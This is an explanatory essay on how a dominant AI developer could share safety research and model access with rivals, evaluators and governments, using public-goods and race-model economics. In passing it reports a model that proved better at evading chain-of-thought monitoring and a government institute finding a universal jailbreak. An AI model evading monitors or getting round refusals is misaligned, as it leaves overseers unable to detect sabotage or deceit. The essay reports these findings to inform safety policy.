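# How a Single Leading AI Developer Can Share Safety Research and Evaluation Access While Others Keep a Say

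## Background: one leading developer and the parties that depend on it

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Few organisations do this because it takes a lot of computing power, money and scarce expertise. Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the field in late 2026. All three released new flagship models within ten days that November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' announcements. Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China build competing models.

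If one AI developer gained a clear lead, everyone else would depend on it for knowledge of how the most powerful systems fail and how to make them safer, and for the chance to test those systems. One problem in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that steer AI, is how such a developer can share both while the others keep some influence over what it does.

### What would make one developer the leader

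A leading developer, or leader, is a company or state-backed project whose AI systems are clearly ahead of all others. A company might take the lead alone by finding a better training method or buying more chips than its rivals. Several developers might merge their staff, chips and models into one project, which would overtake the rest and remove much of the competition. Or a government might fund a project, or take one over, and give it resources and secrecy that no private firm could arrange. The route matters because it determines whom outsiders have to persuade, whether that is a board and its investors, the members of a joint project, or a ministry that may treat results as state secrets.

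Those who depend on a leading developer can judge whether it is "clearly ahead" by asking whether they could learn the same thing elsewhere. This test is more useful to them than a ranking, because a developer can rank first with only a small lead. Suppose the top-ranked company turns away a university group that wants to study deception in AI models. The group loses little if the second-best model is nearly as capable and its owner is more welcoming, but it has no comparable alternative if the nearest rival is a year behind.

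Outsiders can fall back on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run these models without asking permission. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, so an outsider can study, very roughly, the frontier of four months ago. The true gap may be wider, because Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models harder for standard tests.

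### The weaker parties and what they need

The weaker parties are all those who depend on the leader's decisions. Rival developers need its findings about failures and defences, because they will probably build similar systems some months later and run into the same faults. Outside researchers need access to the models themselves, including their internal workings for some methods. Evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or review their developers, need access early enough for a bad result to change a release, and the freedom to report what they find. Other governments need to know what the leader's systems could do to their networks and citizens. The public needs assurance it can rely on without being able to check it. So do users, insurers and investors, whom *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts among those affected by systems they have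 little ability to scrutinise or contest.

Safety research is work on how to make AI systems behave as intended, notice when they do not, and limit the harm people can do with them. One example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or a second AI system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, looking for signs of sabotage or deceit. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this finding from the model's system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a release. Any developer that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring can use the finding.

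An evaluation is a structured test or review of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer manages its risks. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model could break into a simulated corporate network, an attack of 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model could complete it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute also attacked the model's safeguards and, with six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method for getting round the refusals meant to block dangerous requests.

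Five bodies do much of this work or organise it:

- METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models for national-security risks.
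- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's counterpart and also carries out safety research of its own.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association through which large developers exchange safety information and agree on good practice.

METR and Apollo Research have no legal power to demand access to a model. CAISI and UK AISI are government bodies, but they too have tested models before release because the companies allowed it.

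### Public goods, club goods and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning that an owner can easily keep people out. A public good is neither, while a club good is excludable but not rivalrous. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples of public goods, and satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods.

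Journals show that the same piece of knowledge can be a club good or a public good. An article behind a subscription is a club good. If its author posts the finding openly, it comes close to being a public good, because many people can read it without using it up and nobody can take it back. It isn't fully a public good because the developer can withhold the finding completely before publication, and readers still need skill, computing power and perhaps a comparable model to use it afterward. A university without access to a frontier system may understand a new monitoring technique but have no suitable model to test it on.

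Access to an unreleased model is a club good. Several evaluators can work with the same model at once, though this takes computing power and staff time, but each needs credentials that only the owner can issue. Restricted release, the practice of giving a model or its most dangerous functions only to selected users, works the same way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI keeps its security model GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers. Anthropic sells two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everybody, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is sold mainly to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes. TecAdmin lists the same price for both, so access to Mythos depends on Anthropic's vetting rather than on price.

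Free riding means enjoying a good without helping to pay for it. It is the standard trouble with public goods, and Blomquist and colleagues apply the argument to AI safety. A company that invests in safety bears the whole cost, while the benefit spreads to everyone, including competitors who spent nothing. Each has a reason to wait for the others, so the total falls short of what all of them would want. (How well this predicts what a dominant developer would do is a separate matter, since a dominant party may gain enough to pay for the good alone.)

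Access to the model raises a different problem from sharing research. The developer has already built the model to sell or use, so no further incentive is needed, and it can prevent free riding by refusing access to those who do not pay. But it can also refuse access to its critics. An arrangement for sharing research therefore has to get findings produced and published, whereas an arrangement for access has to settle who grants it and on what grounds.

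An evaluator uses access, which is a club good, to produce a report. The report becomes something close to a public good if the developer's terms allow publication. Otherwise, the findings stay with the developer and the parties it has given access.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

No developer holds a lead of the kind described above. The most useful long record of who leads is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. From that point the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months. These figures run through June 2026, and Epoch AI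 published its analysis on 2 July.

A model lasts seven weeks at the top of the index, but the leading company has changed less often. A company can stay first by replacing its own best model with a better one. When Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points to 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani noted that it was the first Anthropic model to lead the index since 2024.

The lead has changed again since the summer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Claude led 167 to 164 on programming tests. By late November the top two models were newer versions from the same companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither performed as well as a competent employee on the real work tasks that Hong gave to six models at Epoch AI (*How good are Fable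 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

A second index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, changed even faster. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next day, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and claimed first place with 59, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reported. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. GPT-6.2 Astra came second when it was released on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

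Even in that ranking, Fable 5.2 leads only when users let it spend the maximum effort on each task. One effort setting lower, the top models tie at 62, as Mowshowitz points out in thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In a third ranking, from *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first.

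All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5 before its launch, but no independent tester could evaluate the unreleased Claude Mythos 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A developer that kept its best system for internal use could be well ahead without any public index showing it, and weaker parties might not find out until the developer chose to tell them.

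### Why the problem exists before a leader does

Each frontier developer already controls outside evaluators' access to its own models, and a single leader would have that control over the whole frontier. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Brundage and colleagues write that when a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so through a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access to its systems and staff, would see more, but someone would still have to set the terms of their work.

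The GPT-5.5 evaluation shows that even a well-equipped government body can depend on the developer for information. After UK AISI found a jailbreak, OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testing confirmed the fix. OpenAI may well have been right, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so outsiders had only the company's word that the safeguards worked. According to Transformer, OpenAI also had no obligation to act on the institute's findings.

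Competition reduces this dependence a little. If one company refuses an evaluator, the evaluator can work with another, and a company that shuts everyone out looks bad beside rivals that do not. A single leader would face less pressure of both kinds, which is a good reason to settle the terms while several developers still have an interest in holding one another to them.

The present balance may also not last. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and a developer can use a new model to help develop its successor before anyone outside has seen it. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its own risk framework, and OpenAI was already using it internally. If such models speed up research substantially, a small lead could compound, because the developer with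 the best model would improve fastest.

That outcome is far from certain. Several companies are automating their research at once, and if all of them speed up by the same factor, the gap between them in months shrinks. So far the rankings show three companies trading places within weeks. But the rankings would miss a lead built on unreleased models, and a developer has the least reason to release a system it uses for its own research.

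## Predicting what a leader will supply unprompted

A leading developer will share some things because it gains by doing so. Outsiders should save their money and political effort for the things it would otherwise withhold. In the 1960s, economists studying trade unions, cartels and military alliances developed a way to predict which things those are. It applies reasonably well to AI, though it needs some changes.

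### When one member pays for everybody

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it, because in a large group each member does better by free-riding on the others. He made an exception for groups in which one member has a great deal at stake.

Let V be the value of a good to the whole group, v its value to one member, and C its cost. That member's share of the benefit is F = v/V. The member gains from paying the whole cost alone if v is greater than C, which is the same as saying:

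F > C/V

A member gains from providing a collective good alone only if its share of the total benefit is larger than the cost as a share of that benefit. Olson calls a group with at least one such member "privileged" and expects it to get the good without any organisation, though he allows that bargaining could still fail if several members could each provide the good alone and all wait for one another. In an "intermediate" group, nobody gains enough to provide the good alone, but members notice who contributes, so the group may or may not get it. In a "latent" group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so members contribute only if they face a selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on what each of them does.

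The public is a latent group. A handful of frontier developers would be an intermediate group, or a privileged one if the leader had a large enough stake in safety. Blomquist and colleagues apply the idea to great powers, which might enforce AI safety standards for their own purposes and thereby benefit other countries.

### A safety tool and an access scheme

Suppose a tool for detecting deception in AI models costs $20 million to build and publish and provides $100 million in total benefit. The leader gets $30 million of that benefit because the tool protects its own products. Its 30% share is larger than the cost, which is 20% of the total benefit, so it builds the tool and ends up $10 million better off. Everyone else gets the remaining $70 million in benefit without paying.

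Suppose a scheme that lets outside researchers study the leader's unreleased model also costs 20 and is worth 100, but the leader captures only 10 because most of the value goes to people who want to know about the model's faults. The leader would lose 10 by running the scheme, so it doesn't. Both projects are worth five times what they cost, and they differ only in who benefits.

The leader's loss of 10 doesn't include the harm from leaked trade secrets and bad publicity. If it expects those to add another 15, its loss grows to 25. The table shows what three remedies would do.

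| Case | Leader's result if it supplies | Result if it refuses | Does it supply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tool | +10 | 0 | Yes |
| Access scheme | −10 | 0 | No |
| Access scheme with leaks and bad publicity costing 15 | −25 | 0 | No |
| Access scheme with those costs and a subsidy of 26 | +1 | 0 | Yes |
| Access scheme with those costs, outsiders paying 18 of the 20 | −7 | 0 | No |
| Access scheme with those costs and an expected penalty of 30 for refusing | −25 | −30 | Yes |

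A subsidy works if somebody raises the money. Suppose there are nine outsiders and each gains 10 from the scheme. None would pay 26 alone, but three could split it at just under 9 each and still come out ahead. Each would prefer, though, to be one of the six who pay nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* notes that any subgroup that could afford to supply a good faces a collective action problem of its own, which resentment of the free riders may make worse.

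Under joint payment, members split the cost of each additional unit of a good in proportion to their shares of its benefit, which is Olson's condition for providing the right amount. Here the leader would pay 2 and the outsiders 18. That split makes the basic access scheme worthwhile for the leader, who would end up 8 better off. It is not enough once leaks and publicity cost the leader 15, because the leader would be 5 worse off even if the outsiders paid the full 20.

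Under a legal duty, the expected cost of refusing is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a regulator catches only half of all refusals, the fine must exceed 50 to outweigh a loss of 25. A duty also gives the leader a reason to do as little as possible to comply, perhaps by offering researchers a few hours with an old model, so the law would have to define access quite precisely.

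Leaks and bad publicity probably call for different treatment. Leaks are a real loss that better security can reduce. Bad publicity is partly the purpose of the scheme, since customers learn that a product is worse than they thought. A subsidy large enough to cover bad publicity would pay the developer for having faults, which is a reason to prefer a legal duty in that case.

Even when the leader supplies something, it will usually supply too little. Suppose it can improve a safety tool in four steps that cost 20 each and are worth 100, 60, 30 and 10 to the group in total. The leader captures 30% of that value, or 30, 18, 9 and 3, so it stops after the first step. The group would want the first three, since each is worth more than 20. A published tool is therefore weak evidence that the leader is doing enough.

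### How the theory fared in NATO

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, extended the argument to countries that share a defence. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each protected by whatever defence the other provides. Big Atlantis values defence more, and the amount it buys for itself already gives Little Atlantis more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone. In the simplest version of the model, Little Atlantis therefore spends nothing. Olson had called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

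Olson and Zeckhauser's test used 1964 figures for NATO's 14 members with armed forces. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across all 14, the size of the economy and the share spent on defence had a rank correlation of 0.49, which was statistically significant and held up after allowing for income per head. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola at the time, and they mention this war as an example of a private national benefit that also adds to an ally's forces.

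This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers one year and few countries, and American forces served purposes well beyond NATO. Two decades later, *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* presented evidence against the free-rider claim and argued that even its meaning was in doubt.

The Portuguese case does suggest another way to get an access scheme started: raising the leader's private benefit from it. If outside researchers found expensive faults before launch, or produced evidence that insurers would accept, that benefit might rise from 10 to more than 20, enough to cover the leader's cost of the basic scheme.

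Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies normally want more members, whereas a firm gains when a competitor fails. If a leading AI developer shares a safety tool that helps a rival win bank customers, the leader loses sales. The 30 in the example therefore has to be net of such losses, and for some tools it could be negative. I expect a leader to share most freely what helps its rivals avoid a scandal that would hurt the whole industry, and least freely what helps them sell.

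Olson and Zeckhauser also noticed that a country can supply more forces to an alliance in return for a larger say in its policy. Countries that get the policy they want then value the alliance more and contribute more, while those that gave up control value it less and contribute less. Similarly, if a leading AI developer gave weaker parties influence over a shared research programme, they would probably put more into it, and the leader might put in less.

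### Leaders that coerce, and groups that manage without one

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied the same reasoning to the world economy in *The World in Depression* (1973). He blamed much of the depth and length of the 1930s slump on the absence of a country that would lend in a crisis and keep its markets open. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. Webb and Krasner's *Hegemonic stability theory* summarises his reasoning that small and medium-sized countries are all tempted to free-ride, so only a dominant one has both the power and the motive to provide stability. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* stresses that Kindleberger's leader must be willing as well as able. A lead in AI makes a developer able to do more safety work but does not make it willing to.

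*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes Kindleberger's benevolent leader, which pays for a public good itself, from a coercive leader, which makes the others pay, much as a government levies taxes. A leading AI developer could offer its safety tools only to companies that adopt its technical standards, or only to researchers who let it vet their papers. Those companies and researchers would get the tools but might still end up worse off.

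Snidal also objected that the theory assumes smaller countries cannot act together. If a few of them gain enough as a group to cover the cost, they can supply the good without a dominant power, so its decline need not end cooperation. Hausken and Plümper built a game-theoretic model of this kind of joint leadership in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*. Gowa reports in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* that the theory's critics also doubted that free trade was a public good.

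Both objections matter for AI. Several second-tier developers could jointly fund a safety tool and test it on open-weight models only four months behind the frontier, but they could not provide access to the leader's unreleased model at any price. Therefore, if the leader withholds help, weaker parties can replace much of the research but have almost no substitute for access.

### Best efforts and weakest links

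Whether a leader's contribution is enough also depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), distinguished global public goods on this basis. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort good, which depends on the largest contribution, because if one country succeeds, everyone is safe. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest contribution, because one country that fails to vaccinate can reinfect the rest. Limiting climate change is an aggregate-effort good, which depends on the total of all contributions.

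Blomquist and colleagues apply the same classes to AI safety. They suggest that breakthroughs in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, could be best-effort goods. Alignment methods, the techniques for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend, fit there too. Only one laboratory has to discover a method, and the leader is well placed to do so because it sees new failures first. But a method protects people only when developers use it, and the leader cannot provide that protection alone, because one careless developer of a dangerous model can undo the benefit of everyone else's care.

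A further obstacle to sharing alignment methods is that many also make models more capable or reliable, and so more valuable to a competitor. Blomquist and colleagues list work that is easier to separate from capabilities, such as tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols and incident response procedures. A leader will probably publish this work sooner.

Evaluation tools are best-effort goods when someone invents them, but aggregate-effort goods when people use them to compare the whole industry. One organisation can write a good test for whether a model will help build a weapon, but nobody can learn how other developers' models perform from the leader's results alone. Publishing a test can spoil it, because developers may train their models on it, deliberately or by accident. Even a generous leader therefore has some reason to share its tests privately.

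A model's weights, its trained parameters, are only as secure as the worst-guarded copy, because a thief needs only one. A leader that is far ahead is the only holder of weights at that level and already has a strong private reason to guard them. Each partner or evaluator that receives its own copy adds another place to steal the weights from. This is a fair argument against handing out copies, but a much weaker one against letting evaluators work with the model on the leader's own machines.

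### Why a leader might accept limits on itself

A leader that could share only what suits it needs a reason to give others a say. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry examined a similar question about why states that had just won a major war sometimes bound themselves with institutions that weaker states could use too. He called this strategic restraint. The winner gives up some freedom of action, and in return the others accept the new order. The winner then doesn't have to coerce them constantly, and the institutions may keep protecting its interests after its power declines. The United States made a bargain of this kind in Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, where it later gave up its majority of the votes.

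The bargain appeals most to a leader that expects its advantage to shrink. A developer whose models speed up its own research might expect its advantage to grow, and so have little reason to build goodwill for later. Companies that do not yet know who will lead are easier to persuade. Suppose three equally placed developers consider a binding promise that whichever pulls ahead will run the basic access scheme. Each has a one-in-three chance of losing 10 units as the leader and a two-in-three chance of gaining 10 as a follower, so each gains about 3 on average. If leaks and publicity raise the leader's loss to 25, each loses a little under 2 on average, and the deal fails. Reducing the risk of leaks could therefore decide whether the companies agree.

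*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives another reason for restraint. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints have more influence when the people making them could leave. But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the most demanding customers leave first, and a monopolist may be glad to see its loudest critics go.

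When one AI developer has a clear lead, outsiders lose much of their power to leave. Employees can still resign, customers can settle for the second-best model, and a government can buy from someone else or refuse permission for a data centre. A leader that fears these losses has a reason to listen, but without that fear it will listen only if somebody pays or compels it to.

### Whether to rely on one leader at all

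Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, describe two camps. One fears what criminals and hostile states could do with powerful models, and wants few organisations to be able to build them. The other thinks the safety argument, sincere or not, leads to a few companies controlling a technology that everyone will need.

The best argument for a single leader is that a lead gives the developer time to test. A developer a year ahead could spend six months testing a model and still release it first. If it were only a week ahead, a rival would release first, and formal race models explore when such pressure leads companies to cut corners on safety. Fewer projects also mean fewer sets of weights to guard. Asawa and Gonzalez, who favour open science, concede that nobody can yet enforce safeguards on an open-weight model after its release.

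But the leader has to choose to spend the time on safety, and Olson's rule applies to that choice as well. Six months of extra testing costs the leader six months of sales, while other people get much of the benefit of avoiding an accident. A leader with a long lead loses less by waiting. Whether that makes waiting worthwhile depends on the leader's share of the benefit, which outsiders can rarely observe.

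In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to concentration itself. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. He also argues that safety depends on correcting errors, which requires many people who are free to look for them. The reversal can support either side, since outside criticism changed the policy, but Anthropic had strong competitors, and a leader without them might be less responsive.

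In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. A merger would end racing among Western developers but might intensify the race with China, and its effect on security was hard to predict. They thought the danger from concentrated power was clearer, because a single project would have no domestic rival to check it. Their argument applies most directly to a deliberate merger. A company that pulls ahead through better research poses the same danger, but preventing it would mean holding that company back.

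Konwinski proposes instead a research commons, a shared institution with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to state-of-the-art models. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but it could still produce safety tools that the leader has no reason to build, and give researchers somewhere else to work. As a middle course between secrecy and unrestricted release, Asawa and Gonzalez want public-interest institutions that give trusted researchers secure white-box access under rules that the developers do not set alone. Given the figures in the example, a leader would not open its model to either kind of institution for free.

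## Sharing safety research and opening models to outside researchers

A leader that refuses to open its model for free may still give away a good deal of safety research, because sending someone a finding costs far less than supervising them inside an unreleased system. But a rival can use a safety method to improve its product, and a criminal can learn from an incident report how to get past a safeguard. A laggard, meaning a developer some way behind the leader, may treat safer methods as a reason to go faster. Whoever designs the arrangement therefore has to decide what to share with everybody and what to share with only some recipients.

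### What to release, and to whom

Safety work can reach outsiders through three channels. Open publication reaches everyone, and nobody can reverse it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share material with one another that they would rather not publish. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In a bilateral transfer, the leading developer gives material to one recipient under a contract that can limit its use and require something in return.

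| Safety work | Who gains most | What could leak | Channel that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as a way in which models evade monitoring | Rivals, researchers, regulators | Clues to how capable the leader's next model is | Open publication, minus sensitive details |
| Tools, such as software for attacking safeguards | Evaluators, universities, smaller developers | Software and test data that also help to train stronger or more dangerous models | Open publication for software, Forum exchange for test questions |
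| Training methods that make models behave as intended | Rivals and their customers | A better product for the rival | Bilateral transfer with conditions |
| Incident data | Developers of similar models, businesses that build on them | Users' private data, attacks that still work | Forum exchange at once, publication after a fix |
| Threat information, such as a model's new skill at finding software flaws | Governments and network defenders | A guide for attackers | Bilateral transfer to defenders, then a summary to the Forum |

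A finding usually has three parts that can be shared separately: the claim, the evidence for it and the details needed to repeat the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels, which separates openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. For example, a leading developer might publish its claim and test results but show the full procedure only to reviewers who accept responsible-disclosure terms. The requirements are strictest for claims that a developer uses to justify releasing a model, and much lighter for exploratory work. That seems sensible, because a company that had to document every early idea to the same standard would probably share fewer of them.

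Developers need to take more care when sharing results from tests of dangerous capabilities, because these results often indicate how capable a model is overall. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that a competitor could learn from them that it is falling behind, and sacrifice safety to catch up. It suggests that developers rely more on alignment results when reporting to one another, report whether a model has crossed a high threshold instead of giving detailed scores, and hold back the rest until release. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers a similar tradeoff for government institutes. Sharing unpolished early results could save others from duplicating work, but could leak capability research if nobody checks the results first.

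Tools are easier to give away. Anyone can download for free UK AISI's testing framework Inspect, Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, and Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source kit for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that general software for safety research could also speed up capability research, and that a rival could use shared computing power to build harmful systems. Publishing test questions about dangerous skills is more directly risky, because someone could train a model on them.

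Training methods are the hardest to sort. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, came largely out of alignment research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A leader that discovers the next such method will have a strong commercial reason to keep it, so the only realistic way for others to get it may be a bilateral transfer that gives the leader something in return. Some practical know-how is less sensitive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that an organisation with long experience of red teaming could help others design outside scrutiny of their models.

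Incident data show how people actually use a system. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites an Anthropic report on criminals and political operators who used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. Other developers can look for the same patterns among their own users if they hear about them soon enough. A report that included a working jailbreak would also help attackers, so the full version should go first to those who can fix the flaw.

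The order in which people are told matters even more for threat information. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early warning system, lists alerting defenders among the benefits of coordination. If the leading developer's new model can find flaws in hospital software, the people who maintain that software need to know before the public does, whether or not they also get early access to the model for cyber defence.

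### When shared safety work can raise risk

Suppose a laggard runs a 10% risk of causing a disaster at its present speed. The leader shares a method that halves the risk at any given speed. If the laggard stays at that speed, its risk falls to 5%. If it responds by moving 2.5 times as fast, its risk rises to 12.5% (2.5 × 5%), and everybody is worse off than before the leader shared the method.

Risk compensation is the name for this response: people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. In the example, total risk is the risk per unit of speed multiplied by speed. If sharing multiplies the first by *a* and the recipient multiplies the second by *b*, total risk rises only when

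*a* × *b* > 1

Here *a* is 0.5, so sharing the method does net harm only if the laggard more than doubles its speed. At 1.5 times the old speed, its risk is 7.5%, and half the benefit remains. Sharing a method that cut the risk by nine-tenths would do net harm only if the laggard became more than ten times as fast.

Many laggards could not speed up that much. A company short of chips or engineers may already be going as fast as it can, and a regulator or a contract may hold it back. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model built with the political scientist Robert Trager, illustrates this with a "performance boundary", a level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers that care little about safety already operate there, so safer methods just make them safer. A fairly cautious developer has room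 to speed up and may do so. According to a footnote, a rise in total risk depends on two restrictive assumptions and is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Competition is more likely to cancel some or all of the benefit.

A recipient can also waste shared safety research by doing less safety work of its own. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and distinguishes it from the decision to build something more dangerous. The two need different remedies. A contract could address crowding out by requiring the recipient to maintain its safety budget, but that clause would not limit how fast the recipient develops AI.

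In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when safer technology makes a race more dangerous. Two states compete to be first to use a technology that gives the winner a decisive advantage. Both learn more as time passes. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each side's payoff by 1. Losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by a smaller amount, which the paper calls enmity because it measures how much a state minds its rival's victory.

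In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one side has a lead. If each use of the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both sides deploy it immediately. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. If a safety advance then lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, both sides stop waiting. With the other settings unchanged, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. If the advance had cut the risk to 5% instead, the chance that the race ends in disaster would have been about 5%.

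So a small safety improvement can remove the fear that was keeping both sides cautious, while a large one makes up for most of the lost caution. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back a safety result until further work has made it reduce the risk substantially. Alternatively, researchers could make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it instead. Between bitter rivals, however, any improvement helps, because they may already be deploying their most dangerous systems. The model uses illustrative numbers, and its players are states with a new weapon rather than companies with customers and regulators. I would not withhold a safety method because of this model alone, but I would ask what the recipient is currently too afraid to build.

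Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a different kind of disclosure: how much rivals know about each other's capabilities. Each of two states starts with some capability and spends part of it on safety. What remains is its performance, *k*. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

exp(*m* × *k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m* × *k*ᵢ) + exp(*m* × *k*ⱼ)]

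The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. At *m* = 10, giving up a little safety therefore greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, but those that are close may cut corners to get ahead. In the main numerical example, openness is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches 6 and more dangerous beyond that. Secrecy can also speed up a race when a state overestimates its rival. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

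For an AI leader, this applies mainly to evaluation results. Publishing evidence of a two-year lead might persuade a distant rival to stop taking risks, while evidence of a two-week lead might encourage a close rival to take more. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the eventual loser can cause a disaster during the race. Each side then benefits less from its own care, which tempts it to invest less in safety. Less capable states may take more care, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but this effect is weaker, so the risk of disaster rises. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest concentrating on the most capable developers in such a case, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Outsiders who find a better safety method should therefore make sure the leader has it, even if the leader shares little in return.

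There is some behavioural evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their position in the race and what had happened in earlier rounds shaped their choices. After controlling for both, their measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict unsafe development. These were exploratory analyses of a game, so they are limited evidence of how a company's board would act. But they agree with the second result in Stafford and colleagues' model, which is that when enmity is high, a laggard close enough to have a chance takes the biggest risks, and can become more careful once it catches up.

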